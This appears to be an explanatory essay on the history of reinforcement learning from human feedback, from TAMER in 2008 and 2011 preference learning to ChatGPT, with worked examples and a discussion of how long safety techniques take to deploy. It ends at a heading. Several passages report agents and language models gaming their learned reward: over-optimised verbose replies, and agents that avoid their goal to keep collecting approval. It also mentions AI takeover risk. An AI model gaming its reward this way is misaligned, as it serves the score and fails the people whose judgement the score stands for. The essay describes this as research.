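# When reinforcement learning from human feedback began, and how long it took to reach ChatGPT

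## What RLHF is and how its lag is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to maximise an objective learned from people's judgements of its behaviour. Most people who have heard of it know it through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said in the announcement that it had trained the model using RLHF. How long RLHF took to reach ChatGPT depends on which work one counts as its start. It took about two years if it began in 2020, when an OpenAI team trained language models to write summaries that people preferred, but more than fourteen if it began in 2008, when Bradley Knox and Peter Stone proposed training a software agent on a person's good and bad signals. It is hard to decide which of these works to call RLHF, but knowing how the method works helps.

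### Learning from a reward, and learning the reward itself

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing on or off at a given temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that brought more reward become more likely, and the thermostat ends up with a sensible rule, such as switching the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. The full sequence of temperatures and actions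 is a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a segment.

Here an engineer could write the reward in one line. That is no longer possible if the aim is a room its occupants find comfortable, and comfort depends on the hour, the draught from the window and what they are doing. Nobody can state the formula, but the occupants can tell a good evening from a bad one. RLHF replaces the engineer's formula with a learned function, the reward model. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to a limited number of the occupants' judgements, and the model then predicts how favourably they would judge evenings they haven't experienced. The policy trains against those predictions because trial and error may take thousands of evenings, and the occupants will lose patience after judging fifty.

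An algorithm can also use people's signals directly as reward, without first training a model of them. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts Suay and Chernova's work, which treated a person's reward exactly like reward from the environment, with TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2008 method, which builds a model of the person's reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes training a model of human preferences and using it as the reward function as a core piece of RLHF. On that view, an agent that learns directly from people's praise and blame is not doing RLHF, even though it is learning by reinforcement from human feedback.

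The judgements can take different forms. Scalar feedback is a number, or a good or bad signal, about one piece of behaviour. For example, someone presses the button for "good" when the heater comes on. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes TAMER's feedback as a value of −1, 0 or 1 attached to a state and an action, which makes fitting a model to it an ordinary regression problem. A comparison is a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another, as when an occupant sees the records of two evenings and picks the more comfortable one.

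*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes qualitative feedback of this second sort as easier for people to provide than numerical rewards but harder for an algorithm to use. Someone who scores an evening's comfort out of ten has to invent a scale and keep to it from week to week, whereas choosing between two evenings requires no scale. But the choice also carries less information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred evening was, or which hour made the difference. The algorithm has to recover numbers from these choices by adjusting the reward model until the evenings people preferred tend to get the higher scores.

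### The three steps for language models

When engineers apply RLHF to a language model, the language model is the policy. In Lambert's account, the prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the reward model gives the complete reply a single score. In the standard set-up, the reply does not determine the next prompt, so one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode. The policy starts as a model that has already learned a great deal from predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, rather than starting at random.

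After this initial training, a model continues the text it is given, which may not answer a user's question. In Lambert's example, one such model completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then produces text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. In the first step of the recipe, engineers therefore fine-tune the model, or train it further, on demonstrations of the behaviour they want. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

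The second step produces the reward model. OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternative replies and asked the trainers to rank them. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model too, often a copy of the one from the first step, modified to take a prompt and a reply and output a single number.

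In the third step, the language model writes replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each update small, and repeated the process several times.

Engineers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. They do this because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and with enough optimisation the language model will find replies that earn high scores without being any good. ChatGPT had a mild form of this problem at its release. It was often too wordy, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimisation.

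### What the lag is, and why anyone wants to know it

The lag of a technique is the time between two public events, one chosen as its proposal and the other as its deployment. For RLHF, the reference end date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, a news report from the time, quotes a post from that day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman about the new interface and reports that anyone with an OpenAI account could use it for free. Where only the year of a proposal is known, the lag is uncertain by up to a year. For example, a proposal made sometime in 2017 gives a lag of anywhere from four years and eleven months to five years and eleven months.

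The lag is measured between two public events, so it leaves out work that wasn't public. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, describes some of this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype that applied the method to language models, but they dropped it because the results didn't look promising enough to scale up.

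The lag also doesn't measure how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, since it requires only that the deployed system used the technique. People close to the work disagree about that contribution. Lambert regards RLHF as the technique that made the success possible. Christiano thinks that people overestimate its practical effect, and that imitation learning, which amounts to stopping after the demonstrations, works nearly as well. If he is right, ChatGPT might have arrived at about the same time without RLHF.

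People usually want to measure this lag because it matters for AI safety. Some researchers expect systems far more capable than today's within years or decades, and a safety technique proposed now can help with those systems only if it is working in real products by then. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the deadline at transformative AI, by which he means AI capable enough to change civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord argues that, for many purposes, people should want their plans to produce results before that point, because plans that take longer are likely to be severely disrupted.

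We can only guess how much time is available for a new technique to come into use. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* estimates that efforts to reduce the risk of an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if the full automation of AI research and development is two to ten years away. A technique with a two-year lag would be ready just about in time if full automation were two years away, but one with a fourteen-year lag would be four years late even if it were ten years away.

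John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, estimated a much shorter lag in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He guessed that, at any time, implementing the best current alignment idea, running some basic tests and deploying it would take about eighteen months. He meant this as an upper bound and thought six months was closer to the truth. If so, the arrival date of powerful AI hardly affects what researchers should work on unless it is very close. When a commenter asked whether he would care about the date if the road to production took five years, Wentworth replied that the difference between powerful AI arriving in ten years and in a hundred would then matter a little, but the difference between thirty and a hundred still mostly wouldn't.

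The history of RLHF is an awkward test of Wentworth's eighteen-month guess. He based the figure on how long complicated software projects generally take, and held that a competent team overruns it only when it hits unsolved research problems. So he could accept that fourteen years passed between TAMER and ChatGPT and say that most of them were spent on research, not implementation. Christiano's own schedule is a more direct test. After getting the method to work on simpler tasks in 2017, he aimed to complete a version for language models in the first half of 2018. The team that eventually did it finished in 2019, still some way short of a product, and in hindsight he thinks his timeline was about two and a half times too optimistic.

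*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* responds to the worry about slow research by arguing that even a badly incomplete research agenda could guide AI systems that later take over part of the work, so a long lag need not make the early stages worthless. The argument depends on these systems being available and trustworthy enough to finish the research. By this standard, a technique can succeed without being in use before capable systems arrive, as long as it is described clearly enough for them to continue the work.

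### Why the starting date is a choice

This is hard to apply to RLHF because its parts came together over more than a decade, some of them in work on problems that had nothing to do with language. Those parts are a model fitted to human judgements, comparisons in place of numerical scores, neural networks as both policy and reward model, a pretrained language model to start from, and a penalty for straying too far from that model. The starting date therefore depends on which parts are considered essential.

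Histories of the field divide the credit among several works. Lambert calls TAMER one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF, and treats a 2017 paper by Christiano and others as the primary reference. Lambert also writes that a 2019 language-model paper has striking similarities to current practice and is the source of much of its vocabulary. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* credits TAMER with explicitly modelling human rewards, and preference-based reinforcement learning with the move to qualitative feedback. It keeps the name RLHF for later work that put more weight on reward models able to generalise. Each history contains more than one "first", so measuring the lag requires choosing one as the starting point.

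The candidates are as follows.

- In 2008 Knox and Stone proposed TAMER, in which a person rewards or criticises an agent as it acts and the agent chooses whatever it predicts the person will like best.
- In 2011 work on preference-based reinforcement learning replaced numerical rewards with comparisons and rankings.
- In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's choices between short segments of behaviour, in Atari games among other tasks.
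- In 2019 a team at OpenAI carried the method over to pretrained language models.
- In 2020 the same team, by then under Christiano, published the work on summaries, which in his view brought the method to the point where it seemed ready for production.

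## 2008: TAMER and the earlier agents trained by human reward

### Praise and blame before TAMER

Researchers were training software with rewards and punishments several years before 2008. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) discusses four earlier systems of this kind, two of which borrowed their method from dog training. In clicker training, an owner teaches a dog to associate a clicker's sound with a treat, after which the click itself works as the reward. In 2002, Kaplan and colleagues tried this on a robot dog, and Blumberg and colleagues tried it on a simulated dog. The simulated dog learned to perform several actions in a row and to connect them with verbal cues. Neither team measured its dog's progress against an explicit standard, and Knox and Stone thought it unclear whether the methods would work for tasks harder than tricks.

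Cobot is a more substantial precedent. It was a chat program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs to act out gestures. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave the program nine actions it could take unprompted every few minutes. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of word game known as a roll call, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish", and the program turned the word into a positive or negative number. Users had long been hugging and spanking Cobot for fun, as Isbell and colleagues mention elsewhere, so the team also counted those gestures as weaker signals.

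Cobot used these numbers as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. It credited each signal to its latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. It also estimated separately for each user how much reward an action would eventually bring, and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room, so that one enthusiastic user couldn't determine how it behaved with everyone else.

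Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of the 254 gave twenty signals or fewer. One user, who clearly loved roll calls, gave 594. The policy Cobot learned for that user chose a roll call 99% of the time, but for the large majority of users the policy stayed close to random. The average reward fell over the five months, which Isbell and colleagues attributed partly to boredom and partly to satisfied users no longer rewarding the program. An algorithm that takes the signal at face value can't distinguish these satisfied users from indifferent ones. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) presented the work at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents, held in Montreal from 28 May to 1 June 2001.

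The fourth predecessor is a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people train it while it ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward each action will bring. At every step, the robot added the person's signal to the task's built-in reward. In a user study, people gave rewards both to judge what the robot had done and to steer what it did next. After Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures.

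Knox and Stone thought TAMER differed from earlier systems because it learned a model of the trainer's rewards. Cobot and the kitchen robot used human rewards as they arrived, much as they would have used points in a game. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer would reward an action and chooses actions by that prediction, so it can carry on after the trainer has left. Knox and Stone also designed TAMER for tasks with far too many states to list in a table. This distinguishes it from the kitchen robot, but hardly from Cobot, which already generalised between states with a linear formula. Stone was also a co-author of the Cobot work.

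### How TAMER works

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone took an ordinary reinforcement learning task, the video game Tetris, and removed its reward function. The agent received no information about the score and learned only from the trainer's evaluations of its play.

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid, here ten columns wide and twenty rows high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Like other researchers, Knox and Stone had the agent choose each piece's final resting place from a list of legal ones, rather than steer the piece as it fell.

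The agent sees the board as a short list of numbers, or features. These are the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them. (Knox and Stone give the total as 22, though the features they list add up to 21.) It represents a move by how much the move changes each feature, written Δf. Every feature has a weight w, and the predicted reward for a move is the weighted sum of the changes:

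predicted reward = Σ wᵢ × Δfᵢ

After watching a piece land, the trainer can send a positive or negative signal. The agent compares this signal with its prediction and adjusts each weight:

error = trainer's reward − predicted reward

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × error × Δfᵢ

The step size α sets how much one rating can change the weights, and it is the only setting the designer has to tune by hand.

Suppose all the weights start at zero and α is 0.1. The agent places a piece that creates one hole, and the trainer rates the move −1. The agent had predicted 0, so the error is −1 and the weight on holes becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1.

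When the next piece arrives, the agent computes the board that would result from each legal placement and predicts its reward. Looking only at holes, a placement that creates two scores −0.2, one that creates none scores 0, and one that clears a row and uncovers an old hole scores +0.1. On the first move every placement scored zero, so the agent chose at random. Now it chooses the placement that uncovers the hole, even though nobody has rewarded it for that before. If the trainer approves with a +1, the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The number of holes fell by one, so the weight becomes −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (−1) = −0.19.

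In a real game, one rating changes many weights at once. If that first piece also raised the third column by two rows, the weight on that column would drop to −0.2, although the trainer may have objected only to the hole. The agent needs later ratings to separate the two effects. When the trainer presses nothing, the agent skips the update, because the trainer may be happy with the current play or may have stepped away.

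The agent always takes the move with the highest predicted reward and ignores whatever rewards might follow. Knox and Stone designed it this way because a human trainer already considers a move's long-term effects when rating it. In Tetris, for example, a hole does no harm at first but may ruin the game twenty pieces later. An agent that learns from the score has to trace the eventual loss back to the piece that caused it, which is one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning. A human trainer sees the hole, knows what it will lead to, and objects straight away.

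Sometimes actions come too fast for the trainer to rate each one before the next. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, addressed this in a second task, Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that the trainer pressed a key in response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each action gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. An action entirely within the 0.4-second window gets 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or three eighths.

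### What the Tetris trainers achieved

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no computer science background, and nobody told them how the agent learned or what features it used. By the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone set this against published results for agents that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
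|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the others but stopped improving at a far lower level than most of them. The zeros make its early lead look bigger than it is, because those methods play at random for their first hundred games or more before changing anything. One version of the relational method cleared about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected it because it had forgotten what it knew by the fifth game and never recovered. TAMER's human trainers also weren't beginners. Knox and Stone explained in 2009 that each person had two practice runs, and that the figures come from a third run in which the agent started from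 nothing.

Knox and Stone were not sure why their agents peaked so low, given that one of the best methods in the table used much the same features. They suspected the constant step size, since other algorithms that make small, steady updates also do badly at Tetris. They also thought the features might be rich enough to describe a good way of playing but not a person's ratings.

Nineteen people trained TAMER agents in Mountain Car, and the researchers compared these agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they had tuned carefully. The TAMER agents did better over the first five attempts, but a version of the standard algorithm tuned for twenty attempts then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. Years later, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* described a TAMER experiment at a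 science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario.

These results support the practical part of the claim for 2008. An agent could learn a fairly complex task from a model of a person's judgements, with no other reward, and the person needed no technical knowledge. But the experiment gives little reason to think the method would scale, and the agents that cleared hundreds of thousands of lines in Tetris did so without human ratings.

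### Whether a rating measures the action

Most Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. Cobot's most devoted users had also given less feedback over time. TAMER handles this by ignoring periods without feedback, but a more serious problem arises if the ratings themselves change as the agent improves, as Knox and Stone expected. They called the trainer's reward function a moving target and guessed that people raise their standards during training, so they wanted a learning method that could follow the most recent ratings.

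COACH, a rival method from 2017, assumes that ratings are relative. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, MacGlashan and colleagues assumed that a trainer praises a good action at first and gradually stops as the agent takes it more reliably. Under this assumption, the rating is an advantage, meaning the difference between the value of the chosen action and the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose a trainer privately values one placement at 10 and another at 4. While the agent picks each half the time, its average is 7, and the good placement is rated +3. Once the agent picks the good placement nine times in ten, the average is 9.4 and the rating falls to +0.6, and it reaches zero when the agent picks that placement every time.

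If people do rate this way, TAMER is fitting a fixed value to ratings that depend on the agent's own behavior. A mediocre move may have earned +3 early on, when everything else was worse, while the best move earns +0.6 now because the trainer has come to expect it. A model that gives both ratings equal weight ranks the mediocre move higher. The agent then goes back to that move, gets punished, and has to relearn to avoid it. Giving recent ratings more weight reduces the problem, but the ratings still depend on the agent's behavior.

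Other researchers did not treat the trainer's feedback as a quantity. Griffith and colleagues took each signal as a judgment that an action was right or wrong, and Loftin and colleagues modelled the trainer's habits so that their agent could learn even when the trainer gave no feedback.

COACH is in one way closer to textbook reinforcement learning than TAMER, because it has a policy and improves it step by step. But it updates that policy directly from the person's signal and never builds a reward model. If a learned reward model is the core of RLHF, COACH is not RLHF, even though it appeared nine years after TAMER.

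### Whether TAMER is reinforcement learning at all

Knox and Stone give the main argument against dating the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback to 2008. They wrote that their algorithm "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm" in the sense of Sutton and Barto, whose textbook defines the field. An agent in that sense maximises its return, which is the sum of all its future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A TAMER agent tries to maximise only r₀, the immediate reward.

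TAMER can be described as reinforcement learning with the discount factor γ set to zero, as Knox and Stone themselves described it four years later. In Q-learning, the agent moves its estimate Q of an action's value towards r + γ × (the best value available in the next state). When γ is zero, the second term vanishes and the agent moves Q towards r, as TAMER does. But this description makes TAMER's reward model the same thing as a value function, so the feature that was supposed to distinguish TAMER from the kitchen robot starts to look like a choice of discount factor.

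It would be odd to exclude TAMER because it maximises an immediate predicted reward, but include ChatGPT. A chatbot's reply is a complete episode with a single score, so there are no later rewards for the language model to maximise either.

TAMER and ChatGPT still differ in how they find a high-scoring action. A Tetris piece has at most a few dozen resting places, so TAMER can score them all and choose the best. A prompt has too many possible replies to score them all, so ChatGPT needed a separate stage of reinforcement learning. TAMER has no policy apart from its reward model, and no second stage of training. That seems to describe what it lacks better than Knox and Stone's remark about immediate reward.

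Knox and Stone (2010) soon supplied the missing stage in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. They took reward models that people had already trained and tried eight ways of using them to help an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in Mountain Car. The simplest was to add the predicted human reward to the task's own reward, with a weight that shrank by 2% after every attempt. Several of the eight did better than either the reward model or the algorithm alone. This also shows that the reward model was more than a value function, since a second algorithm could train on it.

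In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* trained agents using only the reward predicted by models of nineteen Mountain Car trainers. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximised that reward under different discount factors. With γ at 1, which counts future rewards in full, all nineteen models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top. With γ at 0.99, eighteen models led to the same result.

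Knox and Stone blamed what they called positive circuits. People tend to be encouraging. In Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment overall. Suppose a trainer's ratings for driving back and forth average 0.5 per step. With γ at 0.99, doing this forever is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all further reward, so the agent does better by never reaching it unless the trainer's final reward is very large. With γ at 1, the sum is infinite and no final reward is large enough. With γ at 0, the agent takes whichever action the trainer would like most at that moment, and tends to end up at the goal.

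With all nineteen models, the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt when γ was 1 than when it was 0, but did worse at the task, so the poor performance didn't come from a failure to maximise reward. This is an early case of the problem that later led engineers to limit how far language models are optimised against a reward model's score, though here it came from adding up ratings that people never meant to be added up.

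Knox and Stone cautioned that their trainers had been teaching agents that looked only at immediate reward, and had probably adapted to them. So they ran another experiment in which people trained an agent in a small maze while it used the discount factor under test. Agents that gave less weight to the future still did better, and two thirds of the trainers created at least one positive circuit.

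In March 2013, Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* used the same maze but sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the rewards. Their new algorithm, VI-TAMER, planned ahead using a model of the trainer's rewards, revising its estimate of every square in the maze about forty times per step. It learned well with γ at 0.99, and Knox and Stone describe it as the first algorithm to learn successfully from human reward while giving real weight to future rewards. They also found signs that the agent had learned where the goal was, not just which steps its trainer approved of. Such an agent can find another route when its usual one is blocked, and may discover a better route than the trainer knew. However, the maze had only thirty squares, and when they limited planning to squares near the agent, as larger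 tasks would require, the problem with positive ratings returned.

Knox had by then brought much of this research together in his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward* (Knox, 2012), which he defended on 17 August 2012 (Knox, 2012, *The Defense Talk*). It presents TAMER as one solution to the problem of learning from a trainer's signals and points towards more effective ones. The objection about immediate reward therefore applies to the 2008 algorithm but much less to the research that followed from it. If the definition requires a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm training on a learned model of human reward, the count could start in 2010, when training also used the task's own reward, or in 2012, when it no longer did, and both dates are earlier than 2017.

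Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues published in 2018, is open to the same objection, because its agent still takes the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. It replaces the linear formula with a deep neural network, so the agent can learn from the images on a screen. This showed that TAMER could work without a short list of hand-picked features, but by 2018 Christiano and colleagues had already trained neural networks on human judgements.

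### The date

Knox and Stone presented TAMER at the IEEE's 7th International Conference on Development and Learning in Monterey, California, on 9–12 August 2008. A fuller account, with Mountain Car and the method for assigning credit, followed at a conference on knowledge capture on 1–4 September 2009. The 2008 paper already contains the reward model, the update rule and the Tetris experiment, so citing only the 2009 version dates TAMER a year too late. Counting from 9 August 2008, RLHF took fourteen years, three months and three weeks to reach ChatGPT.

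## 2011: preference-based reinforcement learning

Two groups presented ways of learning behaviour from comparisons at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference held in Athens on 5–9 September 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train robots for tasks that an expert could neither demonstrate nor put into a formula. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) wanted to avoid rewards that designers more or less make up, such as the −60 that earlier researchers had assigned to the death of a cancer patient. Neither group cited the other or TAMER, in which a trainer rates single actions. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) still described the field as novel in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* and introduced it through these two papers.

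### Four steps around a robot

Akrour and colleagues had swarms of small robots in mind. The cost of simulating a swarm rises faster than its size, and cheap robots differ enough from one another that simulated results may not carry over to real ones. The expert can't demonstrate the task either, because she can't operate a whole swarm and usually doesn't know what each robot should do to produce the group behaviour she wants. But she can watch two attempts and tell which was better. The method repeats four steps:

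1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks this demonstration against the earlier ones.
3. A learning algorithm fits a return estimate, a function that scores demonstrations and reproduces the expert's ranking as far as possible.
4. The robot tries out new policies by itself, scores them with the return estimate, and picks one to demonstrate next.

They wanted this to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. A function fitted to so little data needs a compact description of what it scores. The policy was a neural network with 121 weights that turned readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. Those weights describe the policy poorly, because a slight change to one can send the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows.

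So Akrour and colleagues described what the robot did. A log records the eight sensor readings and two motor values at every time step. A clustering algorithm compares each record with the ones it has stored, and stores it as a new "sensorimotor state" if it differs from all of them by more than a set threshold on at least one value. One state might be turning right with a wall close on the left. The demonstration then becomes a histogram of the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. The experiments produced fewer than 1,000 states, and no engineer had to decide in advance which of them mattered.

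### From a ranking to a score

The return estimate J multiplies each fraction μ in the histogram by a weight w and adds up the results:

J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

Whenever the expert prefers demonstration B to demonstration A, the weights should satisfy

J(B) − J(A) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

The 1 is the margin, meaning that the better demonstration should win by at least one point. The slack ξ allows exceptions, which the algorithm needs if the expert contradicts herself or if no weighted sum can reproduce her ranking. Among all possible weights, the algorithm picks those that minimise

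½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × (the sum of the slacks)

The first term favours small weights, which keeps the algorithm from overfitting to a few rankings. The constant C sets how heavily the objective penalises weights that violate a ranking.

Suppose there are only two states, facing a wall and moving in the open. In demonstration A the robot spends most of its time facing a wall, and the histogram is (0.8, 0.2). In demonstration B it is (0.3, 0.7), and the expert prefers B. Without slack, the weights must satisfy

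(0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂) − (0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂) ≥ 1

which simplifies to w₂ − w₁ ≥ 2. Weights of (0, 2) would do, but (−1, 1) are the smallest, with squares that add up to 2 instead of 4. They give A a score of −0.6 and B a score of 0.4, exactly one point apart. If C is 1, as it was in the experiments, the algorithm does a little better by accepting some slack. Weights of (−0.5, 0.5) leave a gap of half a point, so the slack is 0.5 and the total cost is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for the larger weights. B still ranks above A.

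The expert judged whole demonstrations, but the weights apply to single states. If A lasted ten steps, eight of them scored −1 and two scored +1, so A's score is the average, −0.6. The return estimate is therefore equivalent to a reward for every time step, derived from comparisons of whole trajectories.

Comparisons also stay valid longer than ratings, which shift if trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. If B was better than A at the start of training, it is still better at the end.

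### Searching for the next demonstration

The return estimate scores histograms rather than network weights, so it gives no direct formula for improving the network, and the robot uses an evolutionary algorithm. It makes seven randomly altered copies of the best network so far, runs each one, computes their histograms and keeps the best. In the maze experiment it did this for ten generations, making 70 trial runs for every demonstration the expert judged.

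States that no demonstration has visited get a weight of zero, so the return estimate alone gives the robot no reason to visit them. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a second term that measures how much a candidate differs from the most similar earlier demonstration. It compares the number of states that only one of them visited with the number that both visited.

In the example with weights of (−1, 1), a candidate with the histogram (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.8. A second candidate spends half its time in a new third state, so its histogram is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and it scores 0.3. The difference term is −1 for the first candidate, which visits exactly the same states as A and B, and about −0.41 for the second. If the term counts in full, the totals are −0.2 and −0.11, so the robot demonstrates the unfamiliar behaviour. If it counts by half, the totals are 0.3 and 0.10, so the robot demonstrates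 the familiar one. The algorithm increases the weight of this term when a demonstration is an improvement and decreases it when one isn't.

### The maze and the two robots

Akrour and colleagues ran all their experiments in a simulator so that others could reproduce them, and they used a rule instead of a person to rank the policies. In the maze, the policy that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner ranked higher, and small differences counted as ties. The task was harder than it sounds because the robot's sensors reached only six centimetres, so all places far from a wall gave similar sensor readings.

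Over 41 runs, the robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the goal. An evolutionary search that learned no return estimate and instead consulted the rule about every candidate needed 140. The advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted the estimate to the network's weights instead of the histograms.

In another experiment, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The rule counted the tiles that either robot explored while the two were close to each other. Most policies sent the robots off separately, and their sensors could hardly tell another robot from an obstacle. The learned estimate cut the number of rankings by a factor of about ten. The preference-based method was slower on a four-by-four grid, where it took about 30 steps to find an optimal policy, while a search that ignored preferences and simply looked for new behaviour took 20.

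The savings in the two larger tasks are the paper's best evidence for learning an objective from comparisons, because the estimate replaces most of the comparisons the expert would otherwise have to make. But the rule ranked demonstrations with perfect consistency and without fatigue, so a person would probably have had to rank more than 39.

### Ranking actions instead of behaviour

Cheng and colleagues built on an existing method that turns reinforcement learning into classification. From a sampled state, the method simulates every available action several times, following the current policy after that action. These simulated continuations are called rollouts. If one action does significantly better than all the others, it becomes a training example for the next policy. Otherwise, the method discards all the results for that state.

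This discards useful information. If two of three actions work equally well and the third makes a balancing pole fall over, there is no single winner, so the original method learns nothing, even though the results show which action to avoid. Cheng and colleagues keep the two comparisons in which a good action beats the bad one, and use them to train a label ranker, a function that takes a state and ranks all the available actions. In their first case study, the ranker consisted of one small neural network for every pair of actions, or 136 networks for 17 actions. Each network casts a weighted vote between its two actions, and the policy takes the action with the highest total.

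This method has no equivalent of the return estimate. The algorithm learns from comparisons between actions in the same state, and it learns only their order, so it produces no score that a second algorithm could maximise. It does not need one, because the agent can choose its action directly from the ranking.

The first case study used pole balancing and Mountain Car, in versions with 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions. Cheng and colleagues trained 750 policies for each version and each method, and counted how many could balance the pole for more than 1,000 steps or get the car out of the valley in fewer than 75. As the number of actions grew, one action was less often clearly better than the rest, and the classification method's best success rate fell, while label ranking's hardly changed. Because the comparisons came from the simulator's numerical rewards, the study shows that label ranking makes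 better use of rollouts, but not that it can learn without a reward.

The second study used no numerical reward. A simulated cancer patient received one of four doses of chemotherapy each month for six months, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. If the patient survived under only one of two treatments, that treatment counted as better. If the patient survived under both, the better treatment had to do at least as well on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. Where one treatment left a smaller tumour and the other was less toxic, Cheng and colleagues didn't compare them, because they didn't want to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

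They trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 more. The learned policy balanced tumour size and toxicity better than any random mixture of fixed doses, while picking each month's dose at random did worse than such mixtures. The learned policy did not beat any of the four fixed doses on both measures, so someone who cared mainly about toxicity would still have chosen the lowest dose.

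Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, turned this work into a general framework in which some pairs of trajectories have no order. They also pointed to chess commentary as an existing source of human judgements. Commentators mark moves on a scale from "!!" for an excellent move to "??" for a blunder, without having to give them numerical values. Earlier chess programs that learned from self-play had ignored these annotations. But chess served only as an illustration, and the two case studies still used simulated comparisons.

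### Fewer questions, shorter clips and mistaken users

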